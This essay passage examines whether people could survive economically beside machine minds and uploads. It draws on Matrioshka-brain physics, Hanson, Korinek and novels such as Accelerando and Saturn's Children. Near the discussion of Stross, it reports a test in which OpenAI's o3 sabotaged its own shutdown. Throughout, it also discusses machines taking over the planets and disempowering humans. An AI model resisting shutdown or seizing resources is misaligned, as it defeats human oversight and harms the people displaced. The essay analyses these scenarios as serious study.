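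This greatly weakens the second of Korinek's three exceptions as a reason for people to go into space. Under that exception, people survive if machines have no use for the fixed factors that people need. On Earth, mild weather, fertile soil and breathable air might qualify. Damp air corrodes machinery, night cuts off sunlight and Earth's gravity makes launches expensive, so machines that could work in space might not bid much for rural land. Away from Earth, people would need to make almost everything from metal and energy, which machines also need.

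### What would living at Saturn involve?

If people did settle around Saturn, it would more likely be because machines had taken the inner planets by force or because the two sides had agreed to separate. Whether people could stay would then depend on energy, Saturn's value to the machines and the journey.

A complete swarm of solar collectors closer to the Sun would block Saturn's sunlight. The same amount of energy would still reach Saturn, but as infrared heat from the backs of the collectors. This heat can't grow crops or power ordinary solar panels, but settlers could run heat engines on it, as the outer shells of a Matrioshka brain would, unless colder shells inside Saturn's orbit had already extracted most of the work it could do.

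They might instead get the machines to leave a gap for sunlight. Eight billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ watts of sunlight, which is one trillionth of the Sun's output and roughly a four-hundredth of what Earth receives. The machines would give up far less than if they left Earth its sunlight, which is itself a tiny share of the Sun's output. But 10 kilowatts each would not allow much comfort. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, and growing it indoors takes all 10 kilowatts if crops turn 2 percent of the light they receive into food and lamps turn half of their electricity into light. Mirrors that concentrated sunlight directly onto the crops would leave more for everything else.

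Fusion would make settlers independent of the machines. A person would need about three grams of fuel a year, assuming the energy yield that Armstrong and Sandberg give for fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen and a power station that turns a third of that energy into electricity. Saturn is mostly hydrogen, a small part of which is deuterium, one of the two forms. Nobody has built a working fusion power station, but a civilisation able to surround the Sun with collectors would probably know how to build one.

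Saturn's gravity would give settlers some protection by making the planet hard to dismantle. A rough calculation shows that pulling it apart would take nearly twenty years of the Sun's entire output, compared with about a week for Earth and less than an hour and a half for Mercury. Saturn is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for computers, though machines that ran on fusion might use the hydrogen. Its moons would be much easier to dismantle, and they contain the rock and ice that settlers would need to build with.

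Getting there would be the hardest part for people with bodies. Suppose each of 8 billion people takes ten tonnes, including themselves, their supplies and their share of the ship. That is a modest allowance, since the International Space Station weighs about 60 tonnes per crew member. Lifting it all out of Earth's gravity takes at least 5 × 10²¹ joules, which is what humanity now uses in eight years. Going on to Saturn nearly doubles that. Machines with a complete swarm could collect that much energy from the Sun in a few hundred-thousandths of a second.

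Rockets could not realistically move everyone off Earth. At ten tonnes per person, 8 billion people would require launching 80 billion tonnes. With 100 tonnes per rocket and 10,000 launches a year, the rate that Musk's plan for orbital data centres would need, this would take 80,000 years. Just keeping up with births, about 130 million a year, would take 13 million launches annually. Unless machines provided the transport, most people would remain on Earth whatever happened there.

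Uploads could travel far more easily. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that storing the connections in a brain takes about 100 terabytes, and that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as bits, could store the data for about as many people as live in Britain. The data for everyone alive would fit in roughly 130 grams. But uploads would need electricity and hardware at their destination, so they would compete with machines for almost everything they used.

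### Would machines want the cold places too?

Landauer's limit gives machines a reason to move somewhere cold. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury argued in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006) that advanced civilisations would move towards the outskirts of the galaxy, where it is colder and computing can be more efficient. If the same applied within the solar system, people who moved outwards would be entering the regions machines preferred.

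A solar-powered machine far from the Sun, however, loses more from weak sunlight than it gains from the cold. A collector at Saturn receives about 1/92 as much energy as one near Earth. If each machine radiates its heat from a panel of the same size, the one at Saturn runs at about a third of the absolute temperature, so each joule can erase about three times as many bits. It can therefore do about 1/30 as much computing. Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit, so the cold would help them much less and the ratio would be closer to 1/92.

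Machines also don't need to travel to Saturn to get cold. The James Webb Space Telescope is at nearly the same distance from the Sun as Earth, and a sunshade keeps its mirror and most of its instruments below 50 kelvin. But the telescope has very little heat to get rid of. A powerful computer at that temperature would need enormous radiators, which could give machines a reason to spread into the outer system once the space closer in was full.

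In the same 1999 exchange about Matrioshka brains, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested a very cold central computer that would avoid erasing anything itself and send its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilisation, or to black holes, to be erased. Bradbury found the black holes interesting but doubted the rest. Keeping a computer colder than empty space takes a lot of energy, and even at 50 to 100 kelvin the radiators would be so large that signals would take a long time to cross the machine.

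Very patient machines might wait for the universe to cool before doing most of their computing. Space is now at 2.7 kelvin and gets colder as the universe expands, so a civilisation that saved its energy until the distant future could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed this in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017) to explain why nobody has seen any aliens, and called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through the summer. If machines in the solar system reasoned like this, they might leave most resources unused for a very long time, but they would probably still stop anyone else from using them up.

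Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument misapplies Landauer's principle by assuming that a computer can get rid of disorder only by sending heat into space. A computer can also transfer its disorder to the vast amounts of matter and energy in the universe that are still in an orderly state. Each bit of order used up this way erases one unwanted bit at any temperature, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting. The reply removes the main reason for machines to leave the solar system alone, but it also weakens the case that they would value cold places for their own sake.

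### Why fast machines would crowd together

Signals can't travel faster than light, so machines that think quickly have a strong reason to stay close to each other. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) includes communication among the physical limits on any intelligent being, whatever its motives or culture.

An upload that runs a thousand times as fast as a human would experience signal delays as a thousand times longer. A signal crosses a city 30 kilometres wide in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would feel to the upload like a tenth of a second, so it could hold a normal conversation with anyone in the city. A signal from Earth to Saturn takes more than an hour, which would feel like at least six weeks, and the upload would wait about three months of its own time for an answer to a question.

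Hanson therefore expects ems to live in a few extremely dense cities on Earth. In *The Age of Em*, these cities are hot, crowded with hardware and unhealthy for humans, who live elsewhere and control most of the remaining land. Ems would pay very high rents for space in a city centre and much less for a field a thousand kilometres away. If machines valued speed above all, people might need to move only as far as the countryside.

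The cities would still need power. Suppose they used 10 trillion watts, half of what humanity uses now. Solar farms that averaged 40 watts per square metre over day and night would need to cover 250,000 square kilometres, which is slightly more than the area of Britain but a small share of the world's land. After five more doublings in power use, the farms would cover slightly more than the area of Australia, and waste heat would be warming the whole planet. Machines could put the collectors in space and beam the power down, but that would save land without solving the heat problem.

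Speed matters less for some kinds of work. A group of ems designing an engine together needs quick replies, but a long calculation that no one is waiting for can run anywhere. Bradbury similarly distinguishes compact machines, which may solve some problems fastest, from Matrioshka brains, which would suit the largest problems. An economy with both kinds of work would have dense cities and a large swarm, and would leave people less room than one with only the cities.

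### Could people keep Earth while machines leave?

It would make more sense for machines to leave than people, since machines are much easier to move. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a factory able to copy itself and build everything else might weigh as little as 30 grams, though they give 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit. Even 500 tonnes would fit on a few large rockets. The machines could then build what they needed from asteroids, where they would get more sunlight than on the ground and their waste heat would not overheat anyone nearby.

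Moravec imagined an arrangement like this in *Robot* (1999). People stay on Earth and live comfortably on taxes paid by robot-run companies. Laws keep the robots tame. Any human or machine that wants to become much more powerful has to leave for space and give up the right to live on Earth.

Moravec did not expect this to last forever. He thought the machines in space, free of Earth's laws, would compete for matter and energy. Those that used both most effectively would grow fastest and keep rebuilding themselves and their surroundings to compute more. He expected the region they transformed to spread outwards and eventually absorb Earth. This troubled him less than it would many of his readers, because he thought the resulting minds might re-create Earth and its people in simulation.

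Earth would have some protection while the machines spread, because taking it apart would require more than seven times as much energy per kilogram as taking apart Mercury. Machines mining metal in space would therefore have reason to start with asteroids, the Moon and the smaller planets. The delay might be long on a human scale, but it could be only a few decades if the swarm grew as fast as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

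The timing on Earth might matter more. Machines would start here, where the factories, power stations and skilled workers are, and at first data centres would be cheaper to build on the ground than in orbit. If the machines' energy use doubled every eighteen months, people would have less than fourteen years to make them leave before the planet warmed by 6 degrees. An agreement to separate would be easiest to enforce before then, while machines still depended on people to run the chip factories and launch the rockets.

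## What have later fiction and its critics made of the idea?

In *Accelerando*, machines take the planets because people can neither stop them nor trade with them. Other novels that put people, uploads and machines in one solar system end differently, usually because they change who owns the hardware or whether a copied mind can refuse to work. Critics of *Accelerando* have asked why minds so unlike ours would keep behaving like companies.

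### Buying time to think

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) takes place around 2050, when people who can afford it have their brains scanned and go on living as software. Computing power trades on a world market, as oil does. Even the richest uploads think roughly seventeen times more slowly than people with bodies. Poorer ones buy whatever computing power is cheap and live even more slowly.

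An upload's subsistence cost is therefore flexible. Suppose a year of experience takes $10,000 of computing, whether it is spread over one calendar year or a hundred. An upload whose savings bring in $100 a year can then live one year per century. If the price of computing doubles, she lives one year every two centuries and notices only that the outside world has sped up. A person who can't afford food dies within weeks, but a slow upload needs only enough money to keep her file stored. Korinek's formula gives each mind a fixed subsistence cost per year, so it leaves out uploads who survive by running more slowly.

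Living slowly also has drawbacks. Nobody will hire an upload who takes a century to do a year's work, so she has to live off her property. She is badly placed to defend it, because if a parliament spends two years debating whether to tax uploads, only about a week passes for her.

In Egan's novel, people with bodies outbid the uploads for computing power. Governments want enormous amounts of it for Operation Butterfly, a scheme to steer typhoons. Paul Durham sells rich uploads places in a simulated universe that he says will continue after its computer stops, and he is right. Egan frees these characters from scarcity by supposing that a mind needs no hardware, an assumption that nobody facing a real shortage could rely on.

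### Holding on to matter

In Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), people can still fight their posthuman neighbours, the "fast folk", who occupy Jupiter and broadcast viruses that wreck electronic computers. Most people belong to the Solar Union, which owns everything in common and has no money. Because of the viruses, the Union uses mechanical and chemical computers instead. An elite force, the Division, guards the frontier and plans to bombard Jupiter with comets.

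In Gans's model of a world without property rights, the strong rob the weak. The Division reasons the same way and concludes that it should strike while it is still stronger. The Union's official philosophy holds that nobody has a right they can't enforce. Bombardment might secure the solar system for people, but it would be mass murder if the fast folk are conscious. The narrator deals with this objection by insisting that they aren't.

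*The Rapture of the Nerds* (Doctorow and Stross, 2012) instead has its characters argue over what to do with Earth's matter. Most minds have moved into a cloud of computing dust around the Sun, about a billion people remain on Earth, and some of the uploaded minds want to turn the planet into more computers. If the cloud had already used up the other three rocky planets, taking Earth would double its supply of rock. Huw, a Welsh potter who hates technology, has to plead for Earth to be spared.

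He has a chance because many of the minds in the cloud used to be people and have relatives on Earth. Machines that had never been human would have no such ties, and the uploads' distant copies might not either. The people on Earth live on what they produce for one another, but they keep their land only as long as the minds in the cloud let them.

### Workers who can't refuse

Hanson's contract lawyer, an upload, can refuse to be copied, but the upload in qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) is copied without being asked. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about an early brain scan of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. His file has spread so widely that anyone with enough computing power can start a copy, put it to work and delete it when it tires. The title refers to a photograph of a model, which engineers used for decades to test image software.

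Acevedo's copies earn no wages, so they don't bid wages down to subsistence. Their users pay for computing and little else. Willing effort is scarce, because a fresh copy cooperates only for a while, and users have worked out routines to keep it cooperative. The story's horror comes from its flat technical tone, but its economic point is that the minimum standard Hanson's lawyer insists on has no force once somebody else owns the worker.

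Hannu Rajaniemi imagines a solar system that relies on the labour of copied minds in a trilogy that begins with *The Quantum Thief* (2010). A few founders and their many copies rule the Sobornost, an empire of uploads. They own vast numbers of enslaved minds, called gogols after the author of *Dead Souls*, which do the empire's work. The founders fear AIs with no human original, so they rely on copying people, much as in Hanson's first scenario.

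Rajaniemi also describes a gentler arrangement, in a walking city on Mars where time is the currency. When a citizen has spent hers, her mind goes into one of the machines that maintain the city, and she works there until she has earned another human life. Everyone takes a turn as a machine, so no class of people is permanently without property. The arrangement depends on honest records, but in the novel somebody has been tampering with the city's memory.

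In *Saturn's Children* (Stross, 2008), humans have been extinct for two centuries, but their robots have kept wages, rent and slavery. A minority of robots, the aristos, own many of the others and control them with implanted chips. Robots are legally property, so a free robot belongs to a company that she runs herself.

Freya, the narrator, is free and poor. She does casual work in a city that floats above Venus and spends much of her wage on a room in a stack of old freight containers. The cheapest passage to the Moon costs 200 Reals, and she thinks she needs another six years to save up, so she saves no more than about 33 Reals a year. Visiting her sister on Eris, a dwarf planet beyond Pluto, would cost tens of thousands, which would take at least three centuries to save at that rate. She wonders whether to sell herself into bondage to get away.

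Freya blames her family's poverty on its freedom. A slave's owner pays only for upkeep, so a free robot who wants the same work can't ask for much more. Her world resembles the end of Korinek and Stiglitz's Malthusian race, except that slavery also holds pay down. Its robots rent rooms, gamble and buy one another drinks, which illustrates Korinek's point that an economy can have customers without humans.

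### Lending across light years

Stross's *Neptune's Brood* (2013), set in the universe of *Saturn's Children* around AD 7000, has extremely patient investors, unlike the hurried ones in *Accelerando*. Founding a colony at another star costs far more than the colony can repay by shipping goods, so it starts deep in debt. It repays its founders by lending to younger colonies.

Banks settle these debts in "slow money". Each payment needs confirmation from a bank at another star, which limits its speed to a third of the speed of light. A payment across ten light years therefore takes thirty years. Because nobody can move slow money quickly, it holds its value long enough to finance projects that last for centuries.

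People have died out and come back three times by then, and they matter very little. A church looks after them as a religious duty. The word "humanity" now refers to their artificial successors.

| Work | What is scarce | Who owns it | What humans live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City* | Computing time | Whoever pays the market price | Wages, or savings once uploaded |
| *The Cassini Division* | Secure territory | The Union in common; the fast folk hold Jupiter | Shared output, without money |
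| The *Quantum Thief* trilogy | Skilled minds | Mostly the Sobornost's founders | On Mars, time earned by working as machines |
| *Saturn’s Children* | Energy, transport and freedom | The aristos | Nothing, as they are extinct |
| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | Matter | People keep Earth while the cloud allows it | What they produce for one another |
| *Neptune's Brood* | Long-term credit | Banks and older colonies | A church's charity |
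| "Lena" | Willing effort | Anyone with the file and a computer | Not described |

In these books, only Egan's rich uploads live on investments, as Caplan expects people in general to do. The absence of comfortable shareholders from the other books is no evidence against his forecast, because such people make dull main characters.

### What Stross believes

Readers of *Accelerando* have often taken Stross for an enthusiast for the singularity. In his 2011 blog essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, he replied that he couldn't rule out superhuman AI or uploading but thought it unwise to live as though either would arrive in his lifetime.

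Stross argues that AI will be shaped by what customers want. Human intelligence evolved to help primates survive, and it comes with sleep, laziness, bad moods and motives of its own. Customers don't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, so he expects builders to leave those traits out and make helpful machines without ambitions. He borrows from the novelist Karl Schroeder the idea of an AI whose sense of self is attached to the person it serves. Such an AI would be no more likely to turn on that person than she would be to shoot herself. Stross also expects ethics to slow the research, since switching off a conscious program might count as murder.

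If he is right, there will be no machine agents, and computers will use land and energy only for their owners. This would rule out the Offspring, the machine minds that dismantle the planets in *Accelerando*, but not the events of the early chapters, where a call-centre worker loses her job to software with no goals of its own.

An early commenter on the essay said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with its own motives tomorrow. A more serious problem is that such motives may appear without anyone asking for them. Hadfield and Koh report a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown, though OpenAI hadn't set out to make a model that would do so. Stross also doubted that a conversational AI would be much use unless it first spent a long time learning about the world around it, as a baby does. But today's chatbots learned mainly from text,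 and many people use them at work.

Stross expects fierce religious opposition to uploading, because a working upload would suggest that people have no immortal soul. He also quotes a 1993 essay by the roboticist Moravec that reads like an early sketch of Economics 2.0, the machines' system of trade in *Accelerando*. Moravec compares an uploaded human among native programs to a deep-sea diver among dolphins. Her simulated body and surroundings make every transaction more expensive, so she has a financial reason to strip them away until little of the human is left. Stross suspects that people's attachment to bodies and nature would keep pulling them back. Both could be right, in which case the uploads who stripped away the most of their simulated bodies and surroundings would do most of the trading.

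By 2017 Charles Stross was more worried about existing companies. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he described corporations as slow AIs, machines that people have built to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration (Boing Boing, 2017). He argued that technology billionaires who fear a runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of businesses they only nominally control.

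A participant in a MetaFilter discussion of the talk *Dude you broke the future* objected to its comparison of companies with AI. The standard example of a dangerous AI pursues one arbitrary goal and ignores everything else, the participant argued, whereas a company has to deal with society and other companies, and can change in response. This is a fair description of companies now, but it would be less true of a company whose customers, staff and suppliers were all software. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a shift in that direction in their account of gradual disempowerment.

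Stross has also told the industry to stop taking instructions from novelists. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes on his weblog, Stross calls science fiction writers entertainers and complains that rich men who read cyberpunk "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Readers still treat his novel as a prediction. In a May 2026 thread about it, one reader pointed out that Manfred sends out software agents through his glasses to do his research and errands, and can barely function when he loses them.

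In 2025 Stross commented on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that current AI was a bubble that would probably burst within months. He also wrote that belief in the singularity repackages Christianity for people who have given up on God. Companies were still expanding their data centres a year later, so his forecast was early, if not wrong. The essay's author agreed that there was a bubble but replied that the internet had survived the dotcom crash. Stross may be right about why the singularity appeals to people, but AI's effect on wages will depend on what the machines can do.

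### Capitalism without people

The critic Steven Shaviro, in his 2009 essay "The Singularity Is Here", reads *Accelerando* as a picture of capitalism that has dispensed with people. On this reading, the machines are less a forecast than a caricature of present-day finance, in which money keeps multiplying after its human owners have dropped out. *Accelerando I*, a 2012 essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, finds a similar satire in the novel's early chapters. It compares Manfred to the financier George Soros because both exploit differences between countries. Amber escapes her mother the same way, by selling herself to a company in Yemen, where an owner's rights override a mother's custody.

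Stross's Offspring are good satire but may be a poor forecast, because a mind that can rewrite its own wants has no obvious need to want growth. In his 2011 essay, Stross criticises libertarians for treating people as rational economic actors, which he calls a drastic simplification, yet the Offspring behave very much like such actors.

Competition gives him a defence. Suppose a thousand minds have one unit of matter each. All but one are content, and the last doubles its holding every year by taking unclaimed matter. After ten years it has 1,024 units, more than the other 999 minds put together. The typical mind needn't be greedy for a greedy one to end up with most of the matter. But the others could have agreed to stop it in the first year.

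This defence explains why machines might want matter, but not why they would have companies, contracts and fraud. *Accelerando* explains these by having its machine minds grow out of automated companies, and real AI also comes from firms that train it to do paid work. Nobody knows how much of that origin would survive repeated redesign.

The collection *Economic Science Fictions* (2018), edited by the sociologist William Davies, asks for stories that do the reverse. In the foreword, Mark Fisher argues that capitalism already runs on fictions, such as brands and financial instruments, and that writers should offer many rival ones, because people can't work towards an economy they can't imagine. *Accelerando* does badly by this standard. Manfred hopes to build a world using two alternatives to the market, his gifts and his planned network of companies, but machines overwhelm it.

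But the novel also touches on an old dispute that Davies describes in his introduction. In 1919 the philosopher Otto Neurath argued that wartime production had shown that a state could plan an industrial economy without markets. The economist Ludwig von Mises answered a year later that people value different things, and that no expert can say whose values are correct. Prices turn those judgements into numbers. A planner with 100 tonnes of steel and no prices can't tell whether people would give up more for bicycles or for hospital beds.

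Economics 2.0 would get round Mises's objection, because machines that could read what every trader wants, and how badly, could allocate the steel without prices. Stross writes that a set of deterministic algorithms for allocating resources has made capitalism obsolete. So he projects capitalism's competition into the future but replaces its markets with something closer to Neurath's planning office.

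### Does Economics 2.0 make sense?

*Speculations on the Future of Economic Models in the Wake of Trans/Posthuman* (Marszalski, 2021) quotes one of the novel's more precise accounts of this system. In it, Manfred's grandson Sirhan explains that the extensions a person needs to take part fully replace her stream of consciousness with a log of bids and requests between separate agents. He says the result is efficient but no longer a conscious human being.

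A system can be an algorithm and still use bids, as an online auction does. But Stross doesn't answer most of what an economist would ask next, including who decides what each agent starts with and whether an agent can turn down a trade. He also leaves it unclear what is scarce. Marszalski concludes that energy and computing power stop being scarce, but then the Offspring would have no reason to take more planets apart. Marszalski also thinks Malthus no longer applies, because output grows far faster than the human population. But the novel's uploads multiply quickly, and Malthus's argument would apply to them.

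Vagueness has a literary purpose here. Writing about the singularity in science fiction, Broderick (2012) places this kind of bewilderment in the tradition of the sublime. He compares a mind beyond the singularity to the angels in Rilke's poems, whose embrace would destroy us.

That effect is a good reason for a novelist to leave the rules out, but it isn't evidence that people would be shut out of such an economy. People already take part in markets they don't understand. A retired teacher can own shares that computers trade thousands of times a second, because a fund manager acts for her. Humans could deal with the Offspring the same way if they had an agent fast enough to trade and honest enough to pass on the proceeds.

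Stross's best answer is that an agent clever enough to trade in that market would also be clever enough to cheat its client. The guide for newcomers to Saturn lists contracts with Economics 2.0 traders, like selling one's identity, as legal but stupid. People's exclusion from the market would then depend less on the speed of trading than on whether they could build an AI they had reason to trust.

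### A kind ending?

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* addresses people who expect AI to arrive gradually, with many competing groups and good defensive technology keeping any one group from taking over. Its author thinks these people tend to imagine only the early years, when life is still recognisable, and recommends the novel because it continues for decades afterwards. The author considers the novel's outcome about the best that people in such a world could plausibly hope for, unless somebody builds a friendly and very powerful AI that can put permanent safeguards in place.

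Life on Saturn gives this reading some support. Food, water, air, power and housing are free, and a citizen who falls incurably ill can pay for a new body. Most newcomers have no skills anyone would hire them for, but they can take out loans for training. The cities also ban limited companies, and the guide refers readers to its entry on the singularity for the reason.

Stross answered that the essay had missed who tells the story. The narrator is Aineko, the robot cat, which runs the last chapter's simulated survivors for its own purposes. He also described the historical figures who keep arriving at Saturn as an attack on the refugees' cities, which have to house and feed them. Stross's comment, made twenty years later, doesn't settle what the book means, but a dishonest narrator would explain why the ending is more cheerful than the events before it.

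The essay gives a different reason for doubting that ending. A single expansionist mind could send self-copying probes to every nearby star, and humans around a brown dwarf couldn't fight them off. The novel also doesn't address Hanson's warning that once all the matter has owners, populations will keep growing until everyone is back at subsistence.

A commenter recalled that the novel's machines stay at home because their economy changes so fast that any trader who leaves it, even briefly, is ruined. By the time a probe reached another star, the system that had funded it would have changed beyond recognition. The commenter found this unconvincing, because a trader who looks only one second ahead could still buy a claim on a distant star if another trader would pay slightly more for it a second later. A long enough chain of such sales would give the star a price today. The debts in *Neptune's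 Brood* similarly connect investors to distant stars.

The chain works, but the price may be tiny. Suppose a star will be worth $1 million to whoever claims it, and a probe takes ten years to get there. If investments at home grow by 5 percent a year, the claim is worth about $614,000 today. At 45 percent, the rate in Hanson's model, it is worth about $24,000. If wealth at home doubled every day, the claim would be worth $1 million divided by a number about 1,100 digits long, which is too little to justify spending anything on the probe.

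The machines in *Accelerando* could therefore stay in their home solar system, however far ahead they plan, because matter there gives them a much higher return. That would protect people only for a time. Wealth can't keep doubling every day inside one solar system, and as the machines used up the last planets, growth would slow and other stars would become worth the journey. The Macxes' brown dwarf is only three light years away, so it would be one of the first places they sent a probe.
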